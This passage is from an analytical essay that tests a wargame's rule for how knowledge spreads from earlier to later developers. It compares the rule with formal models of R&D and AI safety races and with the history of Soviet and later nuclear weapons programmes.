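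The game's most serious gap for a study of diffusion is its missing players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, and that it was hard to represent companies such as Meta and Mistral, which release models for others to use, in the game. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so competitors can get it without theft, a treaty or a hiring campaign. A game built around a few large rivals therefore probably overstates the importance of espionage relative to publication.

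### What players would learn about secrecy and cooperation

A REAIM faction has little reason to keep its research secret, because its success helps rivals just as much either way. In Intelligence Rising, a team that works in secret and defends its systems well may give away nothing, unless the facilitator lets someone else make the same discovery. Players learn that protecting a lead takes effort and can fail.

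The published rules make no allowance for tacit knowledge, so players could also come away thinking that good computer security is enough to keep knowledge from getting out. Poached talent adds a die to whatever its new employer is working on, but the rules list no extra advantage if that is the same project the talent has just left. The REAIM bonus is crude, but it allows for knowledge that gets out without theft.

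The dice in Intelligence Rising could favor joint research more strongly than the REAIM bonus does. Suppose two teams have two units of talent each, and the facilitator lets them combine their dice and share the result. If the technology needs only one success, both teams get it 80% of the time. Working separately, each team has a 56% chance, and both get it only 31% of the time. The chance that at least one team gets the technology is 80% either way, because the teams roll the same four dice, whereas merging two REAIM projects lowers that chance. If the technology needs two successes, combining talent raises the chance that at least one team gets it from 21% to 41%.

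Intelligence Rising depends on partners keeping their word, which is difficult to ensure, while joint research in the REAIM game probably doesn't. Students who play the REAIM game might conclude that cooperation mostly requires agreeing to it. Players of Intelligence Rising see that a partner can sign a treaty and carry on in secret, and that promises are worth more if someone can check them. However, Intelligence Rising may overstate the temptation to defect. When a facilitator offers a team a secret chance to defect shortly before the session ends, the others have almost no time left to punish it. It would be a fairer test if the game continued for several rounds after the treaty.

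## Formal models of races in which rivals learn from each other

A faction in the REAIM game pays for a project and gets fixed odds. It can't get better odds by spending twice as much, and it never has to choose between speed and precaution. Real developers decide how much to spend and how to balance speed against precaution, based partly on what they expect their rivals to learn from them. Economists and political scientists have modeled these decisions mathematically. In some models the spread of knowledge slows a race, and in others it makes the race more dangerous, but the game's odds capture neither effect.

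### How hard each side tries

In the earliest models of research races between firms, from around 1980, a firm that has spent ten years on a problem is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than a firm that started this morning. Later models split a project into stages that a firm has to complete in order. In these models, the firm that falls behind spends less than the leader and drops back further, so the race is effectively over soon after one side pulls ahead.

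Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objects that in real races, competitors who are behind often work harder instead. Celera Genomics was the underdog in 1998 when it set out to sequence the human genome before the Human Genome Project. The project moved its target date forward by two years and worked much faster, but Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000.

In Doraszelski's model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment has two parts, one from its current effort and one from the knowledge it has built up. Because a leader's knowledge still adds to its chances when it spends less, the leader tends to ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. The follower may work less in the early stages, however, if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. A firm responds aggressively to a rival's progress only if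 it already knows a good deal, and competition isn't necessarily fiercest when the two are level.

In Doraszelski's model, firms that fall behind respond with a crash programme even though only a patent is at stake. This response is therefore not peculiar to states in an arms race, which can't simply leave the market.

His model also lets the loser earn something by imitating the winner's discovery. To see how this affects effort in a simplified case, suppose past work doesn't count, research costs half the square of effort, and Korbash and Idaska, the game's two rival states, are evenly matched. Each side's best effort is P − V, where P is the prize for coming first and V is the value of being in a race that nobody has won yet. Imitation makes losing less bad, which raises V and so lowers effort. With a prize of 1 and an interest rate of 10%, each side's effort is 0.70 if the loser gets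 nothing, but 0.42 if imitation gives the loser half the prize. The first success then takes 64% longer on average.

For a state, losing may well be worse than getting nothing. If losing hurts as much as winning helps, effort rises to 1.32. If both states expect the loser to copy the winner's weapon quickly enough to avoid that harm, effort falls back to 0.70. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the finding that easy copying makes it less urgent to come first does not.

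The prior-developer bonus works a bit like imitation, since it makes coming second less of a disadvantage. If players could choose their effort, the bonus would therefore also slow the leader down, but a REAIM player can only decide whether to start a project.

### Joint research between sellers and between armies

IPdigIT's *R&D cooperation or competition* (2010) explains that whether rivalry or cooperation produces more innovation depends heavily on spillovers. The classic treatment is d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), which analyses two firms that can agree on how much research to do while still competing for customers.

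Suppose the firms are Schiller and ALGOR, the two companies in the REAIM game, and both sell the same drone. Each firm first chooses an amount of research, x, which lowers its cost per drone. Each then chooses how many drones to make, and the price falls steadily as their total output rises. Research also leaks, so a firm's cost per drone falls by its own research plus a share β of the other firm's, where β is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if everything does.

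Let a be the price at which nobody would buy a drone, A the unit cost before any research, and b the fall in price for each extra drone sold. Research costs gx²/2, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the firms choose their research separately, each settles on:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bg − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If they choose research levels that maximise their combined profit, each does:

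x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bg − (1 + β)²)

The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. The two terms are equal when β is one half, and the joint level is higher when β is above one half. The table uses a − A = 100, b = 1 and g = 4.

| Spillover share β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
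| 0.75 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.3 |

The threshold is one half because Schiller's research affects ALGOR in two opposite ways. It cuts ALGOR's costs by β, which helps ALGOR sell more, and it cuts Schiller's costs by 1, which takes sales away from ALGOR. In this market, a firm's own costs affect its sales twice as much as its rival's costs do, so the net effect on ALGOR is proportional to 2β − 1. When little leaks, research mostly hurts the other firm, and two firms maximising their combined profit will do less of it. When a lot leaks, each firm's research helps the other on balance. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit and does too little. (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin later published an erratum because a reversed inequality in the original paper had obscured the result for small spillovers.)

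The model assumes that cooperation leaves β unchanged, so the firms coordinate their budgets but share no more of their results than before. Partners in the REAIM game presumably share the whole result, which is closer to β = 1. In the table, joint research at β = 1 is 14.3, which is higher than separate research at any spillover. The threshold of one half therefore applies to agreements about how much to spend, and gives little reason to doubt joint research in which partners pool their findings.

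*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do some research jointly and some separately. With two competing firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and that share rises with spillovers. The two kinds of research reinforce each other, because what the partners share also helps their private projects.

The result is much harder to apply to rival armies. Cheaper drones bring in new customers, so both companies can gain from research, but military strength is largely relative. Suppose a state's benefit is its own strength minus w times its rival's, where w measures how much it minds the rival being strong. Suppose also that a state's strength is its own research plus β times the rival's. Idaska's research then helps Korbash by β and harms it by w. By the same reasoning as before, joint planning raises research only if β is greater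 than w.

If w, the weight each state gives to the other's strength, is 0.8 and half of all research leaks, an extra unit of research is worth 0.6 to the state that does it and leaves the other 0.3 worse off. Their combined gain is only 0.3, so they would choose less research jointly than separately. If only relative strength matters, w is 1, one state's gain from any advance equals the other's loss, and the best joint plan is to do no research, which amounts to arms control. For allies who don't mind each other's strength, w is close to zero, and even a small spillover makes joint planning raise research.

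Commercial and military races also differ in what counts as a good outcome. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin can treat more research and output as good, at least when spillovers are large, because customers benefit. More weapons research isn't obviously good for anyone outside the two armies.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

In the models so far, trying harder costs only money. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study races in which hurrying also raises the chance of a disaster that harms both sides. They have in mind technologies such as biological weapons and powerful AI.

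Each of two states has a given capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. Safety ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins and uses it. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both. Here e is enmity, which is close to 0 between friends and close to 1 between states that find a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

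In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness determines how likely the better performer is to win. At zero decisiveness each side has an equal chance, and at the highest level the better performer is certain to win, however small its lead.

In the most decisive kind of race, with enmity of 0.8, suppose Korbash's capability is 0.2 higher than Idaska's and both states know it. Idaska is willing to cut its safety to a fifth of Korbash's but no further, because below that point it would rather let Korbash win. Korbash has to perform at least as well as an Idaska that has cut that far, so it must lower its own safety to the capability gap divided by enmity, which is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The race then ends in disaster 75% of the time. With a gap of 0.4, the risk would be 50%, and with a gap of 0.8 or more, Korbash could be completely safe.

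Suppose instead that each state knows its own capability but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. In an equally decisive race, a state's best safety level is its own capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1, so weak states take more risk than strong ones.

| Capability of Korbash and Idaska | Disaster risk if both are public | Disaster risk if both are secret |
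|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 75% | 33% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 75% | 83% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 35% | 27% |

Knowing a rival's progress can therefore raise or lower the risk. Two strong states that discover they are close give up most of their safety, while a strong state that discovers it is far ahead can take more care. In this example, secrecy is safer on average. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicity is safer in less decisive races. In their simulation with enmity of 0.9, the switch happens once decisiveness drops below about 6, a level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader roughly a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters that much, cutting corners on safety improves a side's odds only a little, so both sides do less of it.

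Diffusion changes the states' capabilities, whereas spying on a rival's progress changes only what they know. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold capabilities fixed, but their formula shows what would happen if they changed. Suppose Korbash leads by 0.6 in the public race, so the risk is 25%. If leaks then close half the gap, the risk rises to about 63%. A large enough prior-developer bonus could also raise the risk by narrowing the gap, but only where developers can trade safety for speed, which REAIM research doesn't allow.

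The model's historical support is weaker than its mathematics. The main example of a secret race is the American effort to build intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed they were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four and had discovered that it was ahead. But most of its build-up, to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, came after that discovery. Missile counts also do not measure how carefully a state develops something new, which is what the model is about.

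### When catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), presents a model that can lead to the opposite conclusion about gaps. The race runs over many periods, and in each one states can learn more and decide whether to use the technology now or wait. A state takes a large risk if it uses the most powerful version it can build, but it can use a given version more safely if it knows more than that version requires. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology always works and never causes a disaster.

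In one of their examples, the risk of disaster is 11% per attempt with a state's most powerful version and 1% with a version one step below that. The chance of reaching the next level is 1% in each period. Suppose also that 14% of attempts with the basic version end the race, in either a win or a disaster. If Idaska is one step behind Korbash, an attempt gives it a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. If it catches up, the same performance gives it a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster.

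With enmity of 0.9, Idaska gambles even at the worse odds, because losing is nearly as bad for it as a disaster. The race then ends in disaster about 41% of the time if Idaska starts behind and about 7% of the time if the two are level. With enmity of 0.5, a lagging Idaska prefers to wait, and the risk is about 7% either way. Stafford and colleagues find more generally that a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of success with what it already knows. A tie is riskier if enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak.

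The two models give different results for small gaps because they make different assumptions about what a laggard gains by catching up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a stronger laggard in a highly decisive race mainly puts pressure on the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up also learns how to reach the same performance more safely.

The kind of knowledge that spreads therefore matters. Suppose that the basic version settles the race in only 12% of attempts, with the same 11% risk of disaster for a laggard. Idaska's chance of winning with it is then 1%, so it waits, and the overall risk is about 8%. If the basic version instead settles the race 14% of the time but is no safer, Idaska starts gambling and the risk rises to about 41%. Stolen designs could easily have this effect if the thief doesn't also get the tacit knowledge of how the system fails. Hiring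 the leader's safety engineers, by contrast, may make a follower less dangerous.

Better safety knowledge can also raise the total risk. In another example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity of only 0.3, both sides always use their most powerful versions if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. An improvement that lowered the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore stop both sides from holding back and raise the total risk. At high enmity, states are more likely to be using their riskiest versions already, so making those versions safer usually reduces the total risk.

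These figures are probably optimistic, because when several patterns of behaviour are stable, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, and real rivals may fail to settle on it.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

If a laggard's research is dangerous, the leader might benefit from offering it some technology in exchange for stopping. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when both sides would accept such a bargain and keep to it without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

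In their model, each discovery in basic AI brings a steady benefit, and one will eventually turn out to be a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research by either side can cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, the race resumes permanently.

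The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both also avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

One of Stafford and Trager's examples shows why the size of the gap matters. A basic discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a side that has it alone, and the two sides split that value if both have it. The breakthrough gives the winner 1 per period and the loser −4. Both sides value the future almost as much as the present, so a permanent benefit is worth about 20 times its value per period. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's long-run payoff by about 9, while the difference between winning and losing the race is about 100.

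If Korbash is only one discovery ahead, Idaska has too good a chance of winning to accept the deal. If Korbash is three or more ahead, Idaska would accept, but Korbash is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Both would agree to the deal only if the gap is two. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the difference between winning and losing drops to about 40, and they would not agree at any gap because Korbash has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can thus make an agreement possible.

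The gap has to fall in a middle range only when basic discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up racing with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap makes a deal acceptable to both sides.

Korbash could also pay Idaska to stay out. But each discovery Korbash made would put Idaska further behind and weaken its threat to resume racing, until Korbash had no reason to go on paying. Idaska would foresee this and want to start racing before that point, so Korbash would stop paying even earlier, and the deal can unravel from the start. Shared technology keeps Idaska close enough to remain a threat, which gives Korbash a reason to keep its word. Payments do work in some versions of the model, but sharing has the advantage when basic discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far away.

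Stafford and Trager test whether the bargain holds in one version where the laggard can do research in secret and another where the leader can hide its discoveries. In each, it still holds for some parameter values, for instance when the breakthrough is so far off that secret research isn't worthwhile. But it fails in some cases where it would have held with full information.

The deal works only when the race has long to run, though. In the example with a workable gap of two, a leader researching alone takes 25 periods on average to reach the breakthrough. The REAIM game lasts three turns, and in the last one, a promise to share next year or a threat to resume racing gives a rival very little reason to cooperate.

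Stafford and Trager illustrate their model with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons. Countries objected, including several that US intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added articles guaranteeing access to peaceful technology. This fits a model in which leaders share technology because some laggards are uncomfortably close behind.

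The case is weaker evidence that the bargain stops weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager acknowledge research linking civilian nuclear help to a higher chance that the recipient will pursue a bomb, and some of the states that stayed out of the race also had security guarantees from an ally. The scholar Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was meant as a trade, because the United States didn't consider itself bound to help states that signed, and it helped some that hadn't.

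Leakage makes the bargain harder to strike, because a leader can only trade what the laggard can't get some other way. Stafford and Trager point out that limiting the spread of a technology also preserves its value as something to offer in return for restraint. Once a discovery reaches Idaska through spies, publications or departing engineers, Korbash can no longer offer it or threaten to withhold it. The prior-developer bonus is an extreme case of leakage because every rival gets it automatically, so a leader in the REAIM game would have to bargain with grants of access instead.

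## The atomic bomb: what later programmes gained from the first

Formal models can show how leaks would change a race, but not how much a follower actually gains from a leader. The atomic bomb is a good case for studying this. For four years only the United States had it, so the Soviet Union could learn from only one earlier success. More than a dozen other states have since tried to build a bomb, so researchers can check whether projects with more predecessors do better.

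### What the Soviet Union learned, and how

The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science of the Soviet programme from 1942. Michael Gordin, a historian of science, told the Carnegie Council (2010) that the Soviet Union started work on a bomb three times, in 1940, in 1943 and, in earnest, in 1945. It tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after the American bombing of Hiroshima. The Americans had needed three and a half years, so the Soviet Union was slightly slower even though it knew far more at the outset. But it also had worse uranium ore and poorer industry, so comparing the two times reveals little about how much the knowledge helped.

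The simplest thing the Soviet scientists knew was that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not been sure of until about 1943. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's journal, calls this certainty an "incalculable advantage". Its size cannot be measured by comparing programmes, because only the United States has built a bomb without it.

The second source was an official history of the Manhattan Project, the US wartime bomb programme, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The US government released it on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Civilian scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear limit on what anyone could say in public. He let Smyth include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself in one to two years.

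According to Gordin, the Soviets learned from the Smyth Report and other public sources how many plants to build, in what order the main processes came, and what factory workers needed to know. They translated the report and distributed it widely. The American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the translation in 1948 and noticed that it included a sentence about a reactor problem. The Americans had cut that sentence from their second edition, so someone in Moscow had evidently compared the two editions.

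The Soviets also gained from espionage. Gordin estimates that spies supplied about 1,000 pages of useful material, most of it from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist there, and Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, separately passed on the same crucial point about which approach to take. The Soviets still had to work out the rest, but the two reports were more useful than one because each confirmed the other. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that two historians had identified another spy, a man called Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years. Britain's partnership with the American project also gave Soviet intelligence another source. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the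 Manhattan Project chiefly through Britain.

Few people in the Soviet programme saw the stolen papers. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, and Kurchatov showed them only to the heads of large laboratories and their deputies, who had to sign a promise not to pass anything on. The papers could therefore guide decisions at the top, but nearly everyone else had to rely on published material. This fits Gordin's judgment that espionage was important but less so than people tend to think.

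### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet programme are close together, mostly around one to two years. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the programme (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). Georgy Flerov, a Soviet nuclear physicist, told an interviewer that spies such as Fuchs had saved one or two years at most (*The spy who changed everything*, Salon, 2017). Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs alone had sped up the work by one to two years (newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also estimates that Soviet intelligence as a whole saved a year or two.

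The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Dean's estimate covered one spy and the National Security Archive's covered all of them, so both can be exactly right only if the other spies added almost nothing. Dean was also speaking decades before any Soviet archive opened. Flerov had reason to play down foreign help, since his colleagues got the credit for the rest. Holloway has told the Nuclear Museum that much of the Russian material came out only after he had finished his book. Holloway's vaguer range is probably the easiest to defend.

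Still, an estimate of one to two years allows a rough comparison with the REAIM rule. Without espionage, a programme that took four years would have taken five or six, so spying cut the time by between a fifth and a third. Counting from 1943, the cut is between a seventh and a quarter. In the game, the first earlier developer adds 10 points to a base chance of 40%, which reduces the average number of attempts from 2.5 to 2, also a fifth. The historical estimates cover only espionage, not the Smyth Report or the proof that a bomb was possible, so 10 points looks about right or somewhat low for the first follower.

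### Uranium, factories and forecasts

Uranium was the bottleneck of the Soviet project, and spies could not supply it. By the end of the war, Groves had secretly secured 97% of the world's known deposits. Steury describes high-grade ore as containing at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1% or 2%. They mined what they could in the Urals and shipped in ore from Czechoslovakia. Flerov said that the reactors and the plutonium likewise had to come from Soviet plants and Soviet scientists, whatever Fuchs had told them.

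German scientists helped with part of the Soviet programme. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked for a company that made uranium metal for the Third Reich, left for the Soviet Union in 1945 with six colleagues and was soon producing the metal near Moscow. These scientists came from a programme that had failed, or had hardly been a bomb programme at all, but they brought skills that the successful Americans would never have sold. Under the REAIM rule, Germany's work would be useless to a follower because Germany never built a bomb.

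American officials found it very hard to guess how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Gordin points out that they had only two cases to reason from, the United States, which had built a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany, which had never built one. Predictions ran from two years to never. The chemist Irving Langmuir told Congress it would take two and a half years. Groves said 20 years, partly because of his control over the world's uranium, but that control was secret, so he couldn't use it to persuade anybody.

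The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. A June 1947 report had assumed the worst case, in which the Soviets advanced as fast as the Americans had, but its "absolute lower limit" of January 1950 was still four months after the actual test.

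Steury blames the analysts' use of American experience as the timetable for a Soviet bomb, which left too little room for published information, espionage, German expertise and the knowledge that a bomb could work. The analysts did consider espionage and German help, but decided that the shortage of good ore cancelled out any benefit. Their bigger mistake was about the ore. From 1947 they knew that a chemical plant in eastern Germany was shipping 30 tons a month of a purified metal with no plausible use in such quantities except uranium production. The shipments implied a much larger Soviet uranium supply than pre-war geological surveys had indicated, but the analysts trusted the surveys. Even so, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the CIA's director said a few weeks after the test that he didn't think the agency had been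 taken by surprise.

### Seventeen projects

The Soviet case supports the idea that a first success helps the next developer. The REAIM rule also implies that the second, third and fourth successes each help as much as the first. Many experts have believed something similar about the bomb. In 1976, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling expected that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would be able to make one without great difficulty.

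In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 states that definitely decided to build a bomb, leaving out those that only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland. He counts a project as successful when it carries out its first working test, or when the state fields a weapon without one. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average (his figures for individual projects give 7.6). Of the ten launched since, three had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and the outcome of Iran's was still undecided.

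The table sorts his cases by the number of states that had already built a bomb when each project began, using his own dates.

| Earlier developers at the start | Projects that succeeded (years taken) | Projects that did not (years until abandoned) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6) | None | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | France (6), China (9), Israel (15) | None | 3 of 3 |
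| 4 or 5 | India (10), Pakistan (18) | Libya (33), South Korea (8) | 2 of 4 |
| 6 or 7 | South Africa (5) | Yugoslavia (13), Brazil (12) | 1 of 3 |
| 8 or 9 | North Korea (29) | Iraq (9), Syria (6), Iran (undecided after 26) | 1 of 4 |

The success rate never rises as the number of predecessors grows. All seven early projects succeeded, compared with three of the ten after about 1970. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck, because if the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, all seven early ones would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. The evidence that later projects took longer is weaker because it depends on three projects, and South Africa's was faster than five of the seven early ones.

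Hymans admits that all such lists are unreliable, since states hide this kind of work. He made a few changes to an earlier list, dropping Argentina, which he thinks never had a weapons project, and counting Yugoslavia's project as a full one. Neither change matters much, since the later record would be 3 of 11 with Argentina included and 3 of 9 without Yugoslavia. Counting wartime Germany as a serious attempt would make the early record 7 of 8. He also dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure, but using 2006 would shorten the later average by only a year.

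### Why later projects did worse

Hymans's own explanation is how the programmes were managed. Building a bomb takes thousands of skilled people to solve problems that orders alone can't solve, and they do it well only if their leaders give them resources and let them run their own work. He argues that Soviet physicists kept a good deal of autonomy even under Stalin. Most states that have tried to build a bomb since the mid-1960s had weak institutions that made it easy for rulers to interfere, and many rulers did.

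*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) describes how Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s and set its scientists against each other. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of one team how long it would take to build a first machine for enriching uranium. The man thought it would take two years but said one, for fear of displeasing Kamel, who then gave him 45 days. The machine broke on its first run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium.

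China is the opposite case. It was poor, isolated and ruled by a leader who interfered constantly, yet it tested a bomb three years ahead of its target date. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, credits this success to General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from politics. If Nie had been merely competent, Hymans argues, the bomb would not have been ready before the Cultural Revolution sent the country's scientists to work on farms.

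Critics accept that management matters but doubt that it explains so much. Gaurav Kampani, in a set of reviews of the book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress. The same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons, which suggests that Iraq lacked the industry and trained staff for the bomb. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest programme in history despite having the sort of regime that is supposed to fail.

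Hymans replies that institutions lie on a spectrum and that exceptional people can make up for bad institutions. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can always attribute a fast project under a dictator to a good manager. His statistical measure of institutions, which he himself calls very crude, doesn't settle the matter either.

The more conventional explanation is treaty pressure and export controls. Nearly every state has accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Hymans agrees that these measures closed the easiest routes, but argues that they became formidable only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Iraq's huge programme went unnoticed until the Gulf War of 1991. His dates support this argument, since four of the six failed projects had ended by then.

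Even feeble inspections can slow a project. A state that has promised not to build a bomb must hide the work, which makes it harder to buy equipment, recruit openly or ask outsiders for advice. Britain and France did not have this problem. An ally can also press a state to stop, or make a bomb less necessary by offering protection. Hymans's count doesn't separate projects that gave up for such reasons from those that couldn't solve the physics. South Korea, an American ally, abandoned its project after eight years, and five of the ten successful projects took longer.

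Urgency probably explains some of the difference too. Fuhrmann argues that the speed of the Manhattan Project can't be explained without the world war, and that Brazil's project may have drifted because the country had less and less need for a bomb. Hymans answers that several French prime ministers tried to forget about their bomb and France still got one in under six years, while Mao's enthusiasm did his programme as much harm as good. These counterexamples show that urgency isn't decisive, but it could still have an effect, which would be hard to measure with only 17 cases.

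The explanation that matters most for diffusion is that the states trying later were less capable. By 1970, the most capable countries had either built a bomb or decided against it, and Hymans himself argues that many more states have long had the technical means but have chosen not to use them. The later projects therefore had a lower chance of success to begin with, whatever they could learn from others. The states that failed were short of effective bureaucracies, experienced engineers and, in several cases, an industrial base. Money wasn't the problem, since they had higher average incomes when they started than the states that succeeded.

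The falling success rate is therefore not evidence that predecessors are useless. Nobody knows how Libya would have done in 1945, with no published science and nobody to buy from, but it probably wouldn't have done better. The record does show that whatever later states gained from earlier ones was too small to make up for their other disadvantages. If Japan or South Korea started a project now, it might well finish quickly, as Michael Chase suggests in the same set of reviews. South Africa's five years also support this view.

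### Does direct help work?

Libya did not build a bomb, although it had about as much direct help as anyone could buy. If other states' success makes a bomb easier to build, direct help from one of them should make the biggest difference. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, supplied Libya with everything he had for sale. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates, according to Hymans. In the REAIM game, Libya would have had the capability as soon as Khan showed his card.

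Scholars disagree about how much foreign help contributes to later nuclear programmes. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) links technology transfers to the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues that even peaceful help, such as training and research reactors, encourages proliferation, especially when the recipient feels threatened. Hymans thinks that well-run projects gain a lot from foreign help, while badly run ones gain much less and may end up worse off.

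Yugoslavia is his main example of harm from foreign contacts. It began a nuclear energy programme in the 1940s, and those contacts gave its best scientists a way to leave. When Tito ordered a bomb after India's test in 1974, his generals failed to produce one, according to a Carnegie Endowment review of the book (2013). In other cases, people who moved between countries carried knowledge from a leader to a follower, but here they carried it the other way.

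In the exchange that McAllister and colleagues published, Fuhrmann says he struggles to think of a second case like Yugoslavia. India had a similar score on Hymans's measure of institutions, and it clearly benefited from foreign help. Hymans responds that India had inherited an unusually strong civil service and that Fuhrmann has exaggerated his position, because he never claimed that help always backfires. He also cites Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013), a chapter in a book that Fuhrmann co-edited, and says its statistical tests across many countries support him over Fuhrmann.

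Some of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Help may make a government more likely to want a bomb, or to think that it can get one, without making the project more likely to succeed. Kroenig and Fuhrmann could therefore be right that assistance leads to more proliferation even if Montgomery is right that it can hold programmes back. The two sides still favour different policies. Hymans defends civilian nuclear cooperation, while Fuhrmann doubts that helping a government like Syria's would keep it from a bomb. For the prior-developer bonus, only success after the decision to build matters, and the conditional view seems most plausible there. It accounts for both Libya and India, though there is little evidence that help has actually harmed programmes.

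### The bonus compared with the record

With a base chance of 40%, the REAIM rule would give the American project a 40% chance of success, the Soviet and British projects 50%, the next three 70%, and every later project the maximum of 80%. Ten projects at 80% should produce eight successes on average. The chance of three or fewer is below one in a thousand, and if Iran eventually succeeded, the chance of four or fewer would be under 1%. This comparison favours the rule, because the rule treats a project as a single attempt within six to twelve months, while some of these states kept trying for decades.

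The rule is wrong partly because it counts every predecessor equally. Later tests added almost nothing to Hiroshima's proof that a bomb could work, and a state needs a general account like the Smyth Report only once. Later developers do add something, since Pakistan's success created a new seller of nuclear technology, but the fifth developer probably helped later programmes much less than the first did.

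A bigger problem is that the rule gives every faction the same base chance and the same 10-point bonus for what others have done. Followers gain more from a leader's knowledge if they have engineers who can use it and managers who let them. Multiplying the bonus by some measure of the follower's own ability would account for this.

The rule also leaves out what states do to stop others from following. Groves bought up uranium, suppliers restricted exports, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Such measures don't always work; by Hymans's account, the 1981 strike on Iraq persuaded Saddam to start a dedicated weapons project. But states that already had the bomb had good reason to stop others from getting it, and by the 1990s they had become much better at doing so. A new nuclear state can therefore be a source of knowledge for later programmes while also having an interest in stopping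 them.

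## Stealth aircraft: why copying complex weapons is slow

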